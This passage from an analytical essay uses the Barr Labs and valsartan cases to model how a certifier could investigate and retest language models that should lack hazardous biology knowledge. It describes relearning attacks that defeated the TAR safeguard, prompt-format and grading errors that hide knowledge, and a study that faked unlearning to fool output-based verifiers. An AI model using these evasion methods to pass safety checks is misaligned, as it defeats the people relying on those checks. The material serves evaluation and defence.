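BioPharm International argues that the remark about seven passes had no scientific basis and led some companies to adopt a "seven replicate rule" for every failure. Statisticians can calculate the right number from the known variability of the product and the test. The arithmetic above supports this objection. But the companies share the blame, because Wolin wrote "possibly" and refused in the main text to prescribe a number.

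The article mainly objects to making firms investigate before they retest. If good batches fail 5% of the time, a firm that tests 20 of them has a 64% chance of at least one failure. A retest might quickly show that the failure was due to chance, but the staff have to look for a mistake first, and they may be tempted to blame the laboratory just to finish the investigation. I find this less convincing than the objection to the number seven.

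Judge Wolin asked for little more than a conversation and a check of the notes after a single failing result, and he accepted that repeat tests can be part of the investigation. There is little conflict between investigating and retesting a model, because reruns are easy and exact copies preserve the evidence. A certifier can therefore do both at once, as long as it fixed the number of reruns beforehand.

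Wolin's treatment of statistics is easier to fault. He distrusted averages because they hide variation. The article replies that an average estimates a central value and the standard deviation measures the variation, so a laboratory can report both. He also barred outlier tests for chemical results because the United States Pharmacopeia, the official book of drug standards, mentioned them only for biological ones. The article compares this to banning geometry because the book doesn't mention it. The criticism is fair, but a firm that wants to discard a failing result still needs a better reason than that the result was unusual.

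Drug companies raised more practical worries at a September 1993 workshop, covered in the Pink Sheet's *QC Lab Data Must Be Kept and Investigations Documented*. Some said that inspectors were using the ruling as a checklist. Paul Vogel, an FDA official, replied that the agency would look at a firm's actions in context. He expected a reasonable basis for each conclusion, not certainty. He also wanted firms to keep invalidated results and to investigate even after rejecting a batch, as the current guidance does.

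Joel Davis, a former FDA compliance official, warned that firms might drop optional tests so that inspectors couldn't misread the results. Vogel's reply doesn't remove that incentive. AI developers would have it too, because a developer that looks hard for hazardous knowledge in its own models is more likely to find something that endangers its certificate. A certifier could limit the problem by requiring a minimum set of internal tests.

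### Judging the process

Wolin also set a batch failure rate of 10% as the threshold at which failures show that a manufacturing process needs revision. He cited Bolton's testimony for this figure but gave no derivation. The government had calculated rates between 2.0% and 44.4% for 31 of Barr's products, but Wolin would not rely on those figures alone because the government had used its own strict definition of failure.

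A failure rate means little if the firm can choose which batches to count. Wolin therefore required a study of past production to include every batch the firm made by the process in question during the chosen period. The firm could leave out a batch it had rejected solely because of an operator's mistake, but it had to document the reason. He considered five batches too few and advised firms to aim for 20 to 30. If one batch fails, the study needs more than ten batches to bring the failure rate below 10%.

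The 10% figure would be hard to apply to models. A developer may have made only five models with a given pipeline, so one failure would put the failure rate at 20%, while five passes would be weak evidence that the pipeline works. A failure rate of nearly one in ten also seems far too high to tolerate when a single failure could help someone build a weapon.

Wolin's view of prior approval applies better to models. Barr argued that the FDA had approved its procedures when it approved the drugs. Wolin answered that a firm must correct any process that proves inadequate in practice, even if the FDA had approved it. He noted that approval is often based on a smaller batch, and that problems may appear in full production. A pipeline certified on a small model could likewise have problems on a larger one, since Rathi and Radford found that the effect of filtering changes with model size. A developer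 can't rebut a failed check by citing the certificate, because the check is evidence about whether the certificate was right.

Wolin took a similar view of rework, such as mixing a drug again when its ingredients are unevenly blended. He accepted this as an occasional remedy, but thought that frequent remixing often shows that the process doesn't work. Frequent remixing also casts doubt on batches that passed without it. Similarly, a developer's filtered models might keep failing internal tests, and the developer might apply unlearning to each until it passes. A model that passed the first time went through the same unreliable filter and may have passed by luck. Certifiers should therefore ask how many models needed such repairs.

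### Stopping some products and recalling some batches

Wolin found that Barr had broken the law by failing to investigate and by releasing batches on selective data. He thought it might do so again, because it had resisted FDA criticism for at least four years and had reformed only when threatened with a lawsuit. He still refused to shut the company down temporarily, because it had improved and an injunction is meant to prevent harm rather than to punish.

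Instead, Wolin ordered Barr to stop distributing 24 products until it had validated them again by making at least three consecutive batches of each under close control and testing them intensively. Another 15 products also needed new validation studies, but Barr could keep selling them if it followed the court's rules for retesting existing batches and for making and testing new ones. He ordered no new validation for the rest of Barr's 60 products. Even different strengths of the same drug could be on different lists. Barr had to stop selling 250 mg capsules of cephradine, an antibiotic, but could keep selling the 500 mg capsules on conditions. Wolin didn't explain how he chose between the two lists, which makes this part of the remedy hard to copy.

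The government also asked the judge to order a recall of 15 batches already on the market. He reviewed each one and ordered 12 recalled. Barr had released eight of those 12 based on new samples, after the batches had failed both the original tests and the retests.

One of the other recalls involved aspirin with codeine. One of the first ten tablets tested contained 64.8 percent of the stated amount of codeine, well below the outer limit of 75 percent. Barr tested 50 more tablets, which all passed, and released the batch. Wolin ordered it recalled because the product had a history of uneven doses and Barr had no reason to think the first ten tablets were unrepresentative. Fifty passes could not outweigh one failure because the test was looking for differences between tablets, and a good tablet doesn't show that a bad one was fine. Likewise, when testers search a model for hazardous knowledge,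 prompts that elicit none don't cancel out a prompt that does.

He also ordered the recall of a batch of hydrocodone, a painkiller, that had failed a strength test and then passed two retests. Wolin was not satisfied with what he called a 66 percent chance that the passing results were right. He was right that two retests were too few, although the share of tests passed is not the probability that a batch is good.

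Wolin let a batch of propylthiouracil, a thyroid drug, stay on the market because Barr had documented the suspected analyst errors and obtained passing results with the correct standards. He did the same for a batch of hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, that had failed tests of strength and uniformity. Barr had investigated thoroughly, found that its analysts hadn't followed the uniformity test's protocol, and weighed all the data. This decision is hard to reconcile with Wolin's demand for evidence, since Barr blamed the strength results on an analytical error that it couldn't demonstrate. The last of the 15 batches, of spironolactone, dated from 1989 and had failed a test that the Pharmacopeia did not require until 1990.

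Wolin's decisions about batches did not always match his decisions about products. He made Barr stop selling 24 products, including propylthiouracil and the hydroxyzine capsules, but left the contested batches of those two on the market. He recalled the aspirin and codeine batch but let Barr sell the product on conditions. A certifier could likewise suspend a pipeline's certification without withdrawing every model the pipeline produced, or withdraw one model and leave the others from that pipeline available while they undergo new tests.

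Conditional availability suits hosted sibling models, which the developer can take offline if a new test goes badly. For open-weight models, a certifier would have to rely more on delaying releases during the investigation.

### The consent order

Barr later agreed to stricter terms in a consent order, a court order that both sides accept. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services' *Summaries of Court Actions*, Barr had to send the FDA its plan for each remaining validation study before starting work. It also needed the FDA's approval of the finished study before releasing the drug, and it had to pay the agency's inspection and review costs. Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs Out-of-Spec Test Results for All Reintroduced Products Must Be Reported* adds that, for two years after approval, Barr had to tell the FDA about every out-of-specification result for a reintroduced product.

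The FDA eventually confirmed that Barr's factories complied with its manufacturing rules. Pink Sheet's *Barr Labs* reported that by then the company had brought back more than nine products and intended to revive only economically significant ones. Some developers might likewise retire older models rather than pay for a new investigation.

The reporting condition would be useful for a pipeline that regains its certification. For a fixed period, the developer would report every failed internal test, including failures it blamed on the test itself. The certifier could then check those explanations and look for the same failures in other models.

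## The valsartan contamination: from one finding to a recall of many products

Valsartan is a drug for high blood pressure and heart failure. In 2018, regulators learned that a Chinese manufacturer had for years sold valsartan containing N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in humans. Unlike Barr, whose laboratory had failing results to explain, this manufacturer had never recorded a failure because it had no test for NDMA. Within 15 months, regulators had extended the search for such impurities to other manufacturers, related drugs and, in the European Union, every chemically made medicine for humans.

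### An unknown peak and a changed process

Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical made the active ingredient for valsartan tablets in Linhai and sold it to tablet manufacturers. The FDA's warning letter *Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical* (2018) reports that a customer complained to the firm on 6 June 2018 about an unknown peak in a test for leftover solvents. Each substance in such a test appears as a peak on a chart, and the unknown peak was NDMA.

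Huahai had approved a new process for making valsartan in November 2011 to increase its yield and lower its costs. The European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report* (2019) explains how chemicals that each had a legitimate purpose in this process could form NDMA when used together. One step uses azide, a reactive chemical that damages DNA, and Huahai destroyed the leftover azide with nitrite in acid. The solvent, dimethylformamide, can break down into dimethylamine, which reacts with nitrite to form NDMA.

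After investigating, Huahai blamed only the new process. But the FDA also found NDMA in batches that Huahai had made by another process that didn't use that solvent. The firm had not properly considered its other raw materials, reuse of solvents, shared production lines or cleaning procedures.

### From one manufacturer to many

The European Commission ordered a review of valsartan medicines on 5 July 2018, and the FDA announced the first US recalls on 13 July. In August, the FDA reported finding NDMA in valsartan from Hetero Labs, an Indian company that used a similar process. Pharmaceutical Technology's *FDA Expands NDMA Investigation to All ARB Class Drugs* reported that the FDA had by then identified 13 other manufacturers supplying the ingredient to 20 drug companies in the United States.

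In September, the European review expanded to four related drugs that contain the same ring of atoms as valsartan, because manufacturers could use the same risky reaction to make the ring. Testers soon found a second nitrosamine, NDEA, in irbesartan and losartan, and later a third, NMBA, in losartan. The table lists the main recalls for which the FDA's updates or Fortune (2018) reported the number of lots (batches).

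| Company | Drug | Dates | Lots | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teva | valsartan | July 2018 | 80 | NDMA |
| Torrent | valsartan | August 2018 | 14, then all unexpired lots | NDMA |
| Mylan | valsartan | November–December 2018 | 119 | NDEA |
| Aurobindo | valsartan | January–March 2019 | 118 | NDEA |
| Solco | irbesartan | January 2019 | 8 | NDEA |
| Torrent | losartan | December 2018–September 2019 | 239 | NDEA, NMBA |
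| Camber | losartan | February 2019 | 87 | NMBA |
| Macleods | losartan | February–June 2019 | 33 | NDEA, NMBA |
| Teva | losartan | April–June 2019 | 51 | NMBA |
| Vivimed | losartan | May 2019 | 19 | NMBA |

These recalls add up to at least 768 lots, and the real total was higher because the updates give no figure for several other recalls. Torrent, Camber, Macleods and Teva all recalled losartan made with Hetero's ingredient, so a fault at one supplier affected four companies' products.

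A manufacturer can obtain a certificate stating that the tests in the European Pharmacopoeia, Europe's official book of drug standards, are adequate to control the quality of its ingredient. The European body that issues these certificates also reviewed those for all the drugs with the suspect ring. By 31 January 2019, it had suspended seven for valsartan and two each for irbesartan and losartan.

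A shared reaction was a reason to investigate a drug, but it didn't prove contamination. More than half of the companies selling candesartan, another related drug, confirmed that their process included steps that might produce nitrosamines. None of the batch results they submitted exceeded the limits, probably because manufacturers often form the ring early and later purification removes the impurities.

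### Why the release tests missed it

A release test compares a batch with a written specification, and the specification for valsartan set no limit for NDMA. The European Medicines Agency acknowledged in *European regulators make recommendations drawing on lessons learnt from presence of nitrosamines* that nobody had previously recognised nitrosamines as potential impurities in these drugs. Inspections hadn't found the NDMA either, although Brennan (2018) reported in *FDA Spotted Quality Defects at Valsartan Manufacturer Almost Two Years Before Recall* that FDA inspectors had criticised Huahai's quality controls in November 2016 and May 2017.

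Huahai argued that predicting NDMA would have required more than normal industry practice. The FDA replied that normal practice can fall short of the law. However, Citeline's *US FDA Warning Letter Hits Huahai For Failure To Prevent Valsartan Contamination* pointed out that the agency's leaders had earlier suggested the firm could not have known. Huahai's argument has some force, but the firm didn't need to predict NDMA, because its charts from 2012 already showed an unidentified peak in the area where NDMA would appear. Huahai knew of such a peak in its valsartan tests but dismissed it as noise.

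### Setting a limit after the fact

Because there was no limit for NDMA, regulators had to calculate one. They started from the daily dose that gives half of rats tumours, 0.096 mg per kilogram of body weight. Assuming that risk falls in proportion to dose, they divided by 50,000 to find the dose that would cause one extra cancer in 100,000 people over a lifetime. For a person weighing 50 kg, the limit is

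0.096 mg ÷ 50,000 × 50 = 0.000096 mg, or 96 nanograms, a day

This limit amounts to 0.3 parts per million (ppm) in the highest daily dose of valsartan, 320 mg. Huahai's ingredient contained about 60 ppm on average, and its worst batch contained 240 ppm, 800 times the limit.

The European Medicines Agency's safety experts disagreed about whether to set a limit for nitrosamines at all. Some saw no reason to treat them differently from other cancer-causing impurities, for which regulators accept a very small risk. Others wanted to prohibit any process that might form nitrosamines, because manufacturers could avoid the risk entirely. Prohibition is harder to apply to language models, because some hazardous knowledge overlaps with ordinary biology and a certifier will usually have to tolerate some of it.

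A new test can also be too narrow. The FDA's first published method, in August 2018, measured only NDMA. One Huahai batch would have passed that test because its 0.22 ppm of NDMA was within the limit, even though it also contained 30.76 ppm of NDEA, about 370 times the limit for that impurity. The FDA published a method for both impurities in October, and methods that could also detect NMBA the following April.

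A certifier could face the same problem if an outside researcher finds hazardous knowledge by a method the certificate doesn't mention, such as asking in another language. The developer could truthfully reply that its model meets the written standard, which may protect it from an accusation of cheating but doesn't justify keeping the model in use. The FDA judged Huahai's ingredient adulterated because of the firm's poor manufacturing controls, and didn't have to show that any batch had exceeded a written limit.

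The certifier would first have to decide how much of the newly found knowledge is too much, and then run the new check on the stored weights of every model it had certified. Earlier passes don't show whether a model has this knowledge, because the old tests didn't cover it. The certifier should also test for more than the particular gap the researcher found. If it adds questions only in that one language, it may certify a model that reveals the same knowledge in another.

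### Corrective and preventive action, step by step

Regulation 211.192 requires drug makers to investigate failures and keep a written record of the conclusions and follow-up. For the method, the FDA referred Huahai to ICH Q10, a guideline on quality systems from the International Council for Harmonisation, which brings together drug regulators and industry. Q10 distinguishes corrective action, which removes the cause of a problem that has occurred, from preventive action, which removes the cause of one that might occur. Under Q10, companies should also look for root causes and match their effort to the risk. The FDA treats Q10 as non-binding guidance. US rules for medical devices are more explicit. Since February 2026 they have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485, which requires manufacturers to check that corrective actions worked.

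The first step is containment, which limits the harm while the cause is still uncertain. According to Huahai US's *Update on Valsartan API*, the company told customers to stop using the ingredient and then recalled it. On 28 September, after an inspection, the FDA blocked imports of all Huahai's ingredients, and of medicines made with them, until the firm had fully explained the contamination and fixed its quality systems.

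The next step is to find the root cause. Spinei (2019), in *Background on cases of sartans with N-nitrosamine impurities*, reported that some of the factories inspectors visited had investigated only superficially, examining the main series of reactions but overlooking recovered solvents, raw materials and water. Huahai made the same mistake when it blamed a single process. If it had corrected only that process, it would have gone on selling contaminated valsartan made by the other one.

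Corrective action then has to change whatever caused the contamination. The European Medicines Agency recommended avoiding the risky combination of chemicals, for example by choosing a different solvent. A manufacturer could also separate the drug from the leftover azide before adding nitrite, or form the ring earlier so that later purification would remove more of the impurity. But the nitrite was added to destroy azide, which is itself dangerous, so any firm that changed this step also had to prove that no azide remained in the drug.

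Preventive action means looking for the same weakness where nobody has yet found a failure. The FDA told Huahai to assess every ingredient it made for impurities that damage DNA and to revise how it approved process changes. European regulators went much further in September 2019, when they asked companies to assess all chemically made medicines, test those at risk and correct any that contained nitrosamines, according to the European Medicines Agency's *Nitrosamine impurities in human medicines* (2025). They later extended this to biological medicines. The search showed that some drugs can turn into nitrosamines themselves, and about 40% of marketed products may be at risk of this.

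The last step is to verify that the changes worked. The FDA warned that it might withhold approval of new applications involving Huahai until it confirmed that the firm had corrected every fault. GaBI Online's *FDA closes Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical warning letter* (2021) reported that this process ended about three years after the letter. Verification can take a long time because a revised written procedure shows only what a firm intends to do, so the regulator also needs evidence from new batches and, often, another inspection.

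### How a US recall works

Fixing a problem at the factory doesn't fix the tablets already in pharmacies and homes. The FDA generally can't order a company to recall a drug, so the valsartan recalls were formally voluntary, unlike the recall Judge Wolin ordered Barr to carry out. The FDA's recall policy is in Part 7 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations.

The FDA first evaluates the hazard and assigns the recall to one of three classes. Class I covers products that have a reasonable probability of causing death or serious harm. Class II covers products that may cause temporary or reversible harm, or that have only a remote probability of causing serious harm. Class III covers products that are unlikely to cause any harm. Based on the FDA's estimates of the cancer risk, contaminated valsartan fits Class II.

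These classes would fit language models badly. The chance that a particular model helps someone cause an epidemic may be remote, which would suggest Class II, but an epidemic could kill far more people than a bad batch of tablets. A certifier's classes would have to account for how many people a single misuse could harm.

The company also decides how far down the supply chain the recall goes, called its depth, and the FDA reviews this choice. A recall can stop at wholesalers, continue to pharmacies and other retailers, or reach consumers. Most of the first valsartan recalls went to consumers. One of Teva's stopped at the retail level because health workers gave those tablets directly to patients in care facilities, so no patient had a bottle at home.

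Repackagers made the recalls harder. These companies buy tablets and sell them under their own labels, and some stocked both contaminated and clean valsartan. In July 2018, the FDA took several repackagers off its list of unaffected suppliers until it knew more. Developers similarly fine-tune, compress and rename other companies' models, so a search for the original name would miss many copies.

For urgent and serious hazards, Part 7 provides for a public warning when other ways of stopping people from using the product seem inadequate. The company must also plan effectiveness checks, in which it contacts the businesses or people it notified to confirm that they received the notice and acted on it. Depending on the hazard, the company may check all of them, a set share such as 10% or 2%, or none. The FDA terminates the recall once the company has made all reasonable efforts to remove or correct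 the product and it is reasonable to assume that this has been done. The FDA has terminated Camber Pharmaceuticals' valsartan recall.

For a language model, the levels might be the developer's service, the websites and cloud companies hosting the weights, the businesses that built products on the model, and individual users. An effectiveness check on the hosts would involve asking each one to confirm that it had deleted the files, then searching for renamed copies. If the weights were open, the developer could do little more at the user level than ask people to delete their copies.

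### When a recall can hurt patients

Patients who hear that a medicine may cause cancer might stop taking it at once. Untreated high blood pressure increases the risk of heart attack and stroke, and untreated heart failure increases the risk of death. The FDA therefore told patients to keep taking even recalled tablets until they had a replacement or a different treatment. The American College of Cardiology's *Additional ARBs Added to FDA Recall List Due to Contamination* (2019) gave similar advice.

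Estimates of the cancer risk support this advice. The FDA calculated that if 8,000 people took the highest dose of contaminated valsartan every day for four years, there might be one extra case of cancer over their lifetimes. The European Medicines Agency assumed six years of exposure and estimated 21.5 extra cases per 100,000 people from NDMA alone, or 29.5 if patients had also taken NDEA for four of those years. Scaled to four years, the NDMA figure is about one in 7,000, close to the FDA's. Both agencies assumed high exposure and extrapolated from rats. Healio (2019) reported that Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, said the actual risk was probably much lower.

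The European Medicines Agency also decided against cancer screening for exposed patients. Colonoscopy perforates the bowel in about 4 of every 10,000 people screened and causes major bleeding in about 8. The worst-case cancer risk from the tablets was about 3 in 10,000, and nobody knew which organs to examine.

DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA Updates Investigation into Sartan Products; Notes Drug Shortages* quoted the FDA as saying in January 2019 that valsartan was already in short supply and that other products might follow. In March, the FDA decided to tolerate some losartan with up to 9.82 ppm of NMBA, about ten times the interim limit of 0.96 ppm. The exception would last for the roughly six months that manufacturers needed to make clean supplies. If risk depends on total dose, six months at the higher level adds only about 7% of the exposure from 70 years at the interim limit. The exception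 was sensible because the extra risk was small and limited in time, and a shortage could have harmed patients quickly.

Withdrawing a language model could also harm people, for example if a hospital relied on it, but the argument for delay is weaker than it was for losartan. Losartan patients accepted a small risk to themselves in return for treatment, while the risk from a model with weapons knowledge falls mostly on people who get no benefit from it. Users can also often switch to another model within days. A certifier might reasonably block public access at once but give a hospital time to switch.

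### Correcting a removal pipeline

Suppose a developer replaces its data filter with a cheaper one that fails to recognise hazardous papers written in Russian. A year later, testers find knowledge from those papers in one certified model. The developer takes that model offline and applies unlearning until it passes the test. This repairs one model, but it is neither a corrective nor a preventive action under Q10's definitions, because the filter is unchanged. Other models trained on the same data may still contain the knowledge, and the next model probably will too.

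Huahai had treated some of its materials in much this way. Two batches of chemicals used to make valsartan failed a test because of an unknown impurity. The firm planned to identify the impurity but never did. It reprocessed both batches and released them for further production.

The developer would first repair the filter and screen the data again. This would protect future models but leave existing ones unchanged, so the developer would also have to find every sibling trained on data from the faulty filter. It could then retrain or retire those that contain the knowledge. Retraining would be expensive, so a developer might prefer to apply unlearning to each sibling instead. Knowledge can easily return after unlearning, so the certifier should accept this only as a temporary measure for hosted models.

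Preventive action would extend to failures that haven't happened yet. The developer could check whether its filters miss hazardous papers in other languages, or Russian papers on other hazardous subjects. It could also require staff to test any new filter on known hazardous documents before using it, since this failure, like Huahai's, began with a change meant to save money. If several developers bought the same filter from one supplier, the certifier would have to warn all of them, much as regulators traced Hetero's ingredient to four companies.

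The certifier could verify the repair by planting hazardous test documents in the data and counting how many get through the new filter. It should then test a model trained on the newly filtered data, using the check that exposed the original failure and others the developer hasn't seen. It should also test the model's ordinary abilities, because a stricter filter might remove so much harmless biology that the model becomes useless to doctors.

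This work could take months, and deadlines may slip, as they did in the valsartan case. European regulators first gave companies three years to test and correct their chemically made medicines, then extended the deadline to October 2023 because sensitive tests were hard to develop. A certifier should decide at the start which sibling models may stay available during the work, on what conditions, and when that permission expires.

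## Tamper-resistant training retested: when the test may be at fault

A developer whose model fails a relearning test may well blame the test. Researchers had such a dispute over TAR (tampering attack resistance), a training method meant to stop removed knowledge from returning when someone trains an open-weight model further. Its inventors reported in 2024 that it worked. A second group reran their tests on the same published model and recovered most of the knowledge. Nobody had certified the model, but both groups published enough detail to show where their results differed.

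### What TAR claimed

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built the safeguard in two stages. They first applied an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text. Then they rehearsed attacks. In each of 750 rounds, their software simulated short bursts of further training on hazardous text, 64 steps long, and adjusted the original weights so that such training would achieve less. The second stage looks for the weights θ that minimise

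λ_TR · E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and E is the average over the attacks. L_TR is low when the attacked model's predictions about hazardous text are close to random. L_retain measures damage to other abilities, and the two λs weight the two losses.

The first release claimed resistance to up to 5,000 steps of further training, based on 28 attacks. The revised paper reports 26 attacks of 500 steps on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each run with three random seeds. Without a safeguard, the model scored 70.5% on the WMDP biology questions. With TAR, it scored 28.1% before the attacks and 35.2% on average after them. With RMU, its score rose from 31.2% to 64.9%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

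### What the second group found

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) repeated three of the original attacks with the inventors' code. It ran each 1,000-step attack five times, changing only the random seed, which sets the order of the training text. The inventors had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third raised the score to about 45%. Those figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the original report was accurate but incomplete. The most successful run of each attack scored above 60%.

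Qi and colleagues also recovered the knowledge more reliably after small changes to the set-up, either altering the learning-rate schedule or replacing TAR's original training code with a widely used library. They suspect that TAR worked largely by making the first few steps of an attack so unstable that the attack wrecked the model. If so, any steadier form of training would get past the defence.

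Tamirisa and colleagues later found that their own tests had missed the variation because a software library had been replacing their random seeds with a default one. As a result, the test attacks presented the text only in orders already used in the model's defensive training. After fixing this, they saw the same variation at 1,000 steps, but still found that TAR held for 500 steps against nearly all of their attacks.

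They also found a fault in the removal process. The text they had used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities contained a lot of the material they were trying to remove. They cleaned the text and trained a second model. Qi and colleagues used that model for the reruns described above, so cleaning the data didn't make the safeguard durable. The second model also gave garbled answers to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" and scored 4.8% on school mathematics problems, compared with 74.4% for the unprotected model.

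The reruns refute the claim about thousands of steps. The narrower claim about 500 steps survives in part, though Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR is less resistant to some forms of training that use less compute. It is normal for researchers to narrow a claim after criticism, but a developer shouldn't be able to save a certificate that way, because users relied on the original promise. If the model was certified to resist 1,000 steps, it failed, and a promise of 500 would need a new certificate.

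Later work found the same weakness in unlearning generally. According to *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), training on a small part of the removed material can quickly bring back much of the rest.

### What would count as a laboratory error

A drug laboratory in Phase I of an investigation needs clear evidence of a mistake before it discards a failing result. The likely mistakes in a model check, each needing different evidence, are a wrong prompt format, a grading error, a contaminated question set, and training during the test that teaches the model the answers.

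Qi and colleagues measured the effect of prompt format by asking the same WMDP biology questions with a start-of-text marker, with the formatting Llama-3 uses for chat messages, with both, and with neither. They counted the answer letter with the highest probability as the model's answer. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Plain question | Start marker | Chat formatting | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
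| No safeguard | 71.1 | 73.2 | 56.5 | 50.2 |
| First TAR model | 24.0 | 39.8 | 30.0 | 35.4 |
| Second TAR model | 28.1 | 24.3 | 25.1 | 25.1 |

A single marker raised the first TAR model's score by almost 16 points. The unprotected model lost as many as 23 points in an unsuitable format, although its knowledge hadn't changed. A wrong format usually hides knowledge, so it is a better explanation for a pass than for a failure. A model that answers hundreds of biology questions correctly in an odd format still knows the answers. To check for a format error, a certifier can ask an unprotected model the same questions in the same format. If that model also does badly, low scores in that format don't show that a model lacks the knowledge.

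Some of the low scores in the table were grading errors. With chat formatting, the first TAR model tended to reply in sentences, so the letter it gave the highest probability at the start did not reliably indicate its answer. When people or GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, graded the full replies, the TAR model's score rose above 45%. Graders can also score a model too high, for instance by giving credit for a fluent but wrong account of a laboratory method. If the certifier has kept the outputs, experts who don't know which model wrote them can regrade them to check for either kind of error. The failure stands unless the corrected score meets the pass mark.

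A question set is contaminated if its questions and answers were in the model's training data. WMDP has been public since 2024, so a model trained on web text could have memorised parts of it without learning much other virology. To show contamination, the developer would have to find the questions in its training data. The certifier would then write new questions on the same subjects. If the model did no better on these than a clean model, the first score was misleading. The developer would still have to explain how the original questions got past its filter.

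The hardest error to rule out is that a relearning test taught the model the knowledge it was supposed to detect. *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) requires that the training text in such tests give no direct information about the test questions. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) found that elaborate prompts can cause the same problem, since they too can give the model new information. Diamant and colleagues dropped one automated attack because the prompts it generated often leaked clues or partial answers.

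RepNoise is a safeguard meant to keep a model from complying with harmful requests. Qi and colleagues found that 75.3% of the items in its original tests also appeared in the text used to attack the model. A developer could fairly ask a certifier to throw out a failure on a test with that much overlap. But the overlap can't explain why the RepNoise model largely went back to answering harmful questions after Qi and colleagues trained it on just 100 harmless examples.

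They ran a similar test on TAR, training the TAR model only on text that TAR's inventors had set aside as safe to keep. Its score on the hazardous biology questions largely recovered. They argue that the knowledge must have been in the model all along, because training can't restore knowledge from text that doesn't contain it. This is convincing if the text is free of that knowledge, but another language model had sorted the text and may have labeled some relevant passages as safe.

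The best way to settle this is to give the same training to a comparison model known to lack the hazardous knowledge. If the comparison model reaches 60% as quickly as the certified model did, both models learned the answers from the training. If the comparison model stays near 25%, the certified model already had the knowledge.

### Identical copies and worst-case claims

Every copy of a model's weights is the same, so when five relearning runs give five different scores, all the variation comes from the test. Tablets from the same batch can differ, so a chemist who gets two different results has to ask whether the tablets or the measurements varied.

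A run with a new seed is a new attack on the same model rather than a repeat of the old measurement. It may succeed where the others failed, so the highest score isn't necessarily noise. A true retest would involve asking the further-trained copy from the highest-scoring run fresh questions. The certifier has to save that copy, because even the same seed may not reproduce it. Yang and Yeung note that the low-precision arithmetic they used gives slightly different results each time.

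A certificate of removal is a worst-case claim that nobody can recover the knowledge within the stated training budget. One valid recovery refutes that claim, however many other attempts fail. If an attack works in one run out of five, someone who tries it five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once. Repeating the attack until it succeeds is a fair imitation of what an attacker would do, even though the same practice would be misleading in a drug trial.

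The failed attempts do help measure how much computing an attack takes. An attack that works once in 50 runs takes, on average, 50 times as much as one that always works. The certificate should state whether its computing limit applies to each run or to all runs together. Suppose each run is 1,000 steps and the knowledge comes back only on the fifth. The model fails if the limit is 1,000 steps per run, but if the limit is 1,000 steps in total, the attack used 5,000 and doesn't count against the model.

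Qi and colleagues compare this kind of limit to a safe's rating. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a break-in that takes an hour doesn't disprove it.

Averages are a poor way to report a worst-case claim. The original TAR results were averaged over 28 attacks, 20 of which were variations on training with the same text. Only two used LoRA, a method that uses less compute by training a small set of added parameters, and those two largely broke the safeguard. If two attacks out of 28 raise the score from 25% to 70% and the rest do nothing, the average rises by only about three points.

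Looking only at the best run also has a drawback, because with enough attempts one will eventually score well by luck. A model that guesses on 40 four-option questions will average 25%, but the best of 20 runs will typically reach about 38%. On the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, luck rarely moves a guessing model's score more than two or three points from 25%, so it can't explain a score of 60%. When the list of questions is short, the certifier should confirm the result by testing the saved copy on new ones.

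### Passes that prove too little

The known test errors in the TAR case all made the model look safer than it was. A developer has little reason to look for such errors, so the certifier has to.

Tests that only question a model are especially prone to false passes. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* points out that such tests give only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour. Even a large set of attacks can miss knowledge that direct questions reveal. When Diamant and colleagues applied the unlearning method SimNPO to Zephyr-7B, another open language model, the model scored 45.6% on direct biology questions but only 41.4% under their most successful attack. A certifier should therefore include the score on direct questions when looking for the highest score.

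A dishonest developer could also rig the outputs to pass the test. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) tried two ways of faking the removal of training images from image classifiers. To fake the removal of a whole class of images, they retrained only the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into a label. For individual images, they left the model unchanged and replaced its predictions for those images. Verifiers that relied on outputs accepted the fakes 97.0% of the time for classes and 97.7% of the time for individual images.

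Their own verifier compares the internal activity of the original and supposedly unlearned models, and it rejected more than 99% of the fakes. The main experiments used ResNets, a standard family of image classifiers, on small photographs and faces, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. The verifier also needs the original model, and a model trained on filtered data from the start may not have one. A change in internal activity also doesn't prove that knowledge is gone. RMU changes that activity greatly, yet further training can undo its effect. The verifier could catch a developer that had done nothing, but it might pass one whose unlearning was shallow.

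The substitution trick is easier to prevent. It depends on controlling the software around the model and knowing the test questions in advance, so a certifier could block it by running the weights on its own machines and keeping the questions secret.

Yang and Yeung used their experiments with invented facts to examine whether a certifier can do without a comparison model retrained from scratch. They tested nine open language models, each with fewer than two billion parameters. Their screen compares the probability a model assigns to the forbidden facts with the probability it assigns to similar invented facts it was never taught. Both are measured relative to the same model before it learned any invented facts. Across 45 combinations of model and random seed, the screen rejected every model that still had the facts and accepted 44 of the 45 retrained without them.

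However, only 28% of the unlearned models that passed the screen were statistically equivalent to models that had never learned the facts. Many methods had suppressed only the wordings used during unlearning, and paraphrases could still recover the facts.

An early version of the screen couldn't have failed anything. It ranked four forbidden facts against four untaught ones. With m forbidden facts and n untaught ones, the smallest p-value (the probability of so extreme a ranking by chance) is

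1 / C(m + n, m)

where C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n. For four and four, that is 1/70. Yang and Yeung were comparing up to 20 unlearned models at a time, and the usual correction for multiple comparisons required 0.05/20, or 1/400, before the screen could reject the first of them. It therefore rejected none of 820, regardless of what they knew. With 16 untaught facts the smallest p-value dropped to 1/4,845, and the screen rejected 498 of the same 820.

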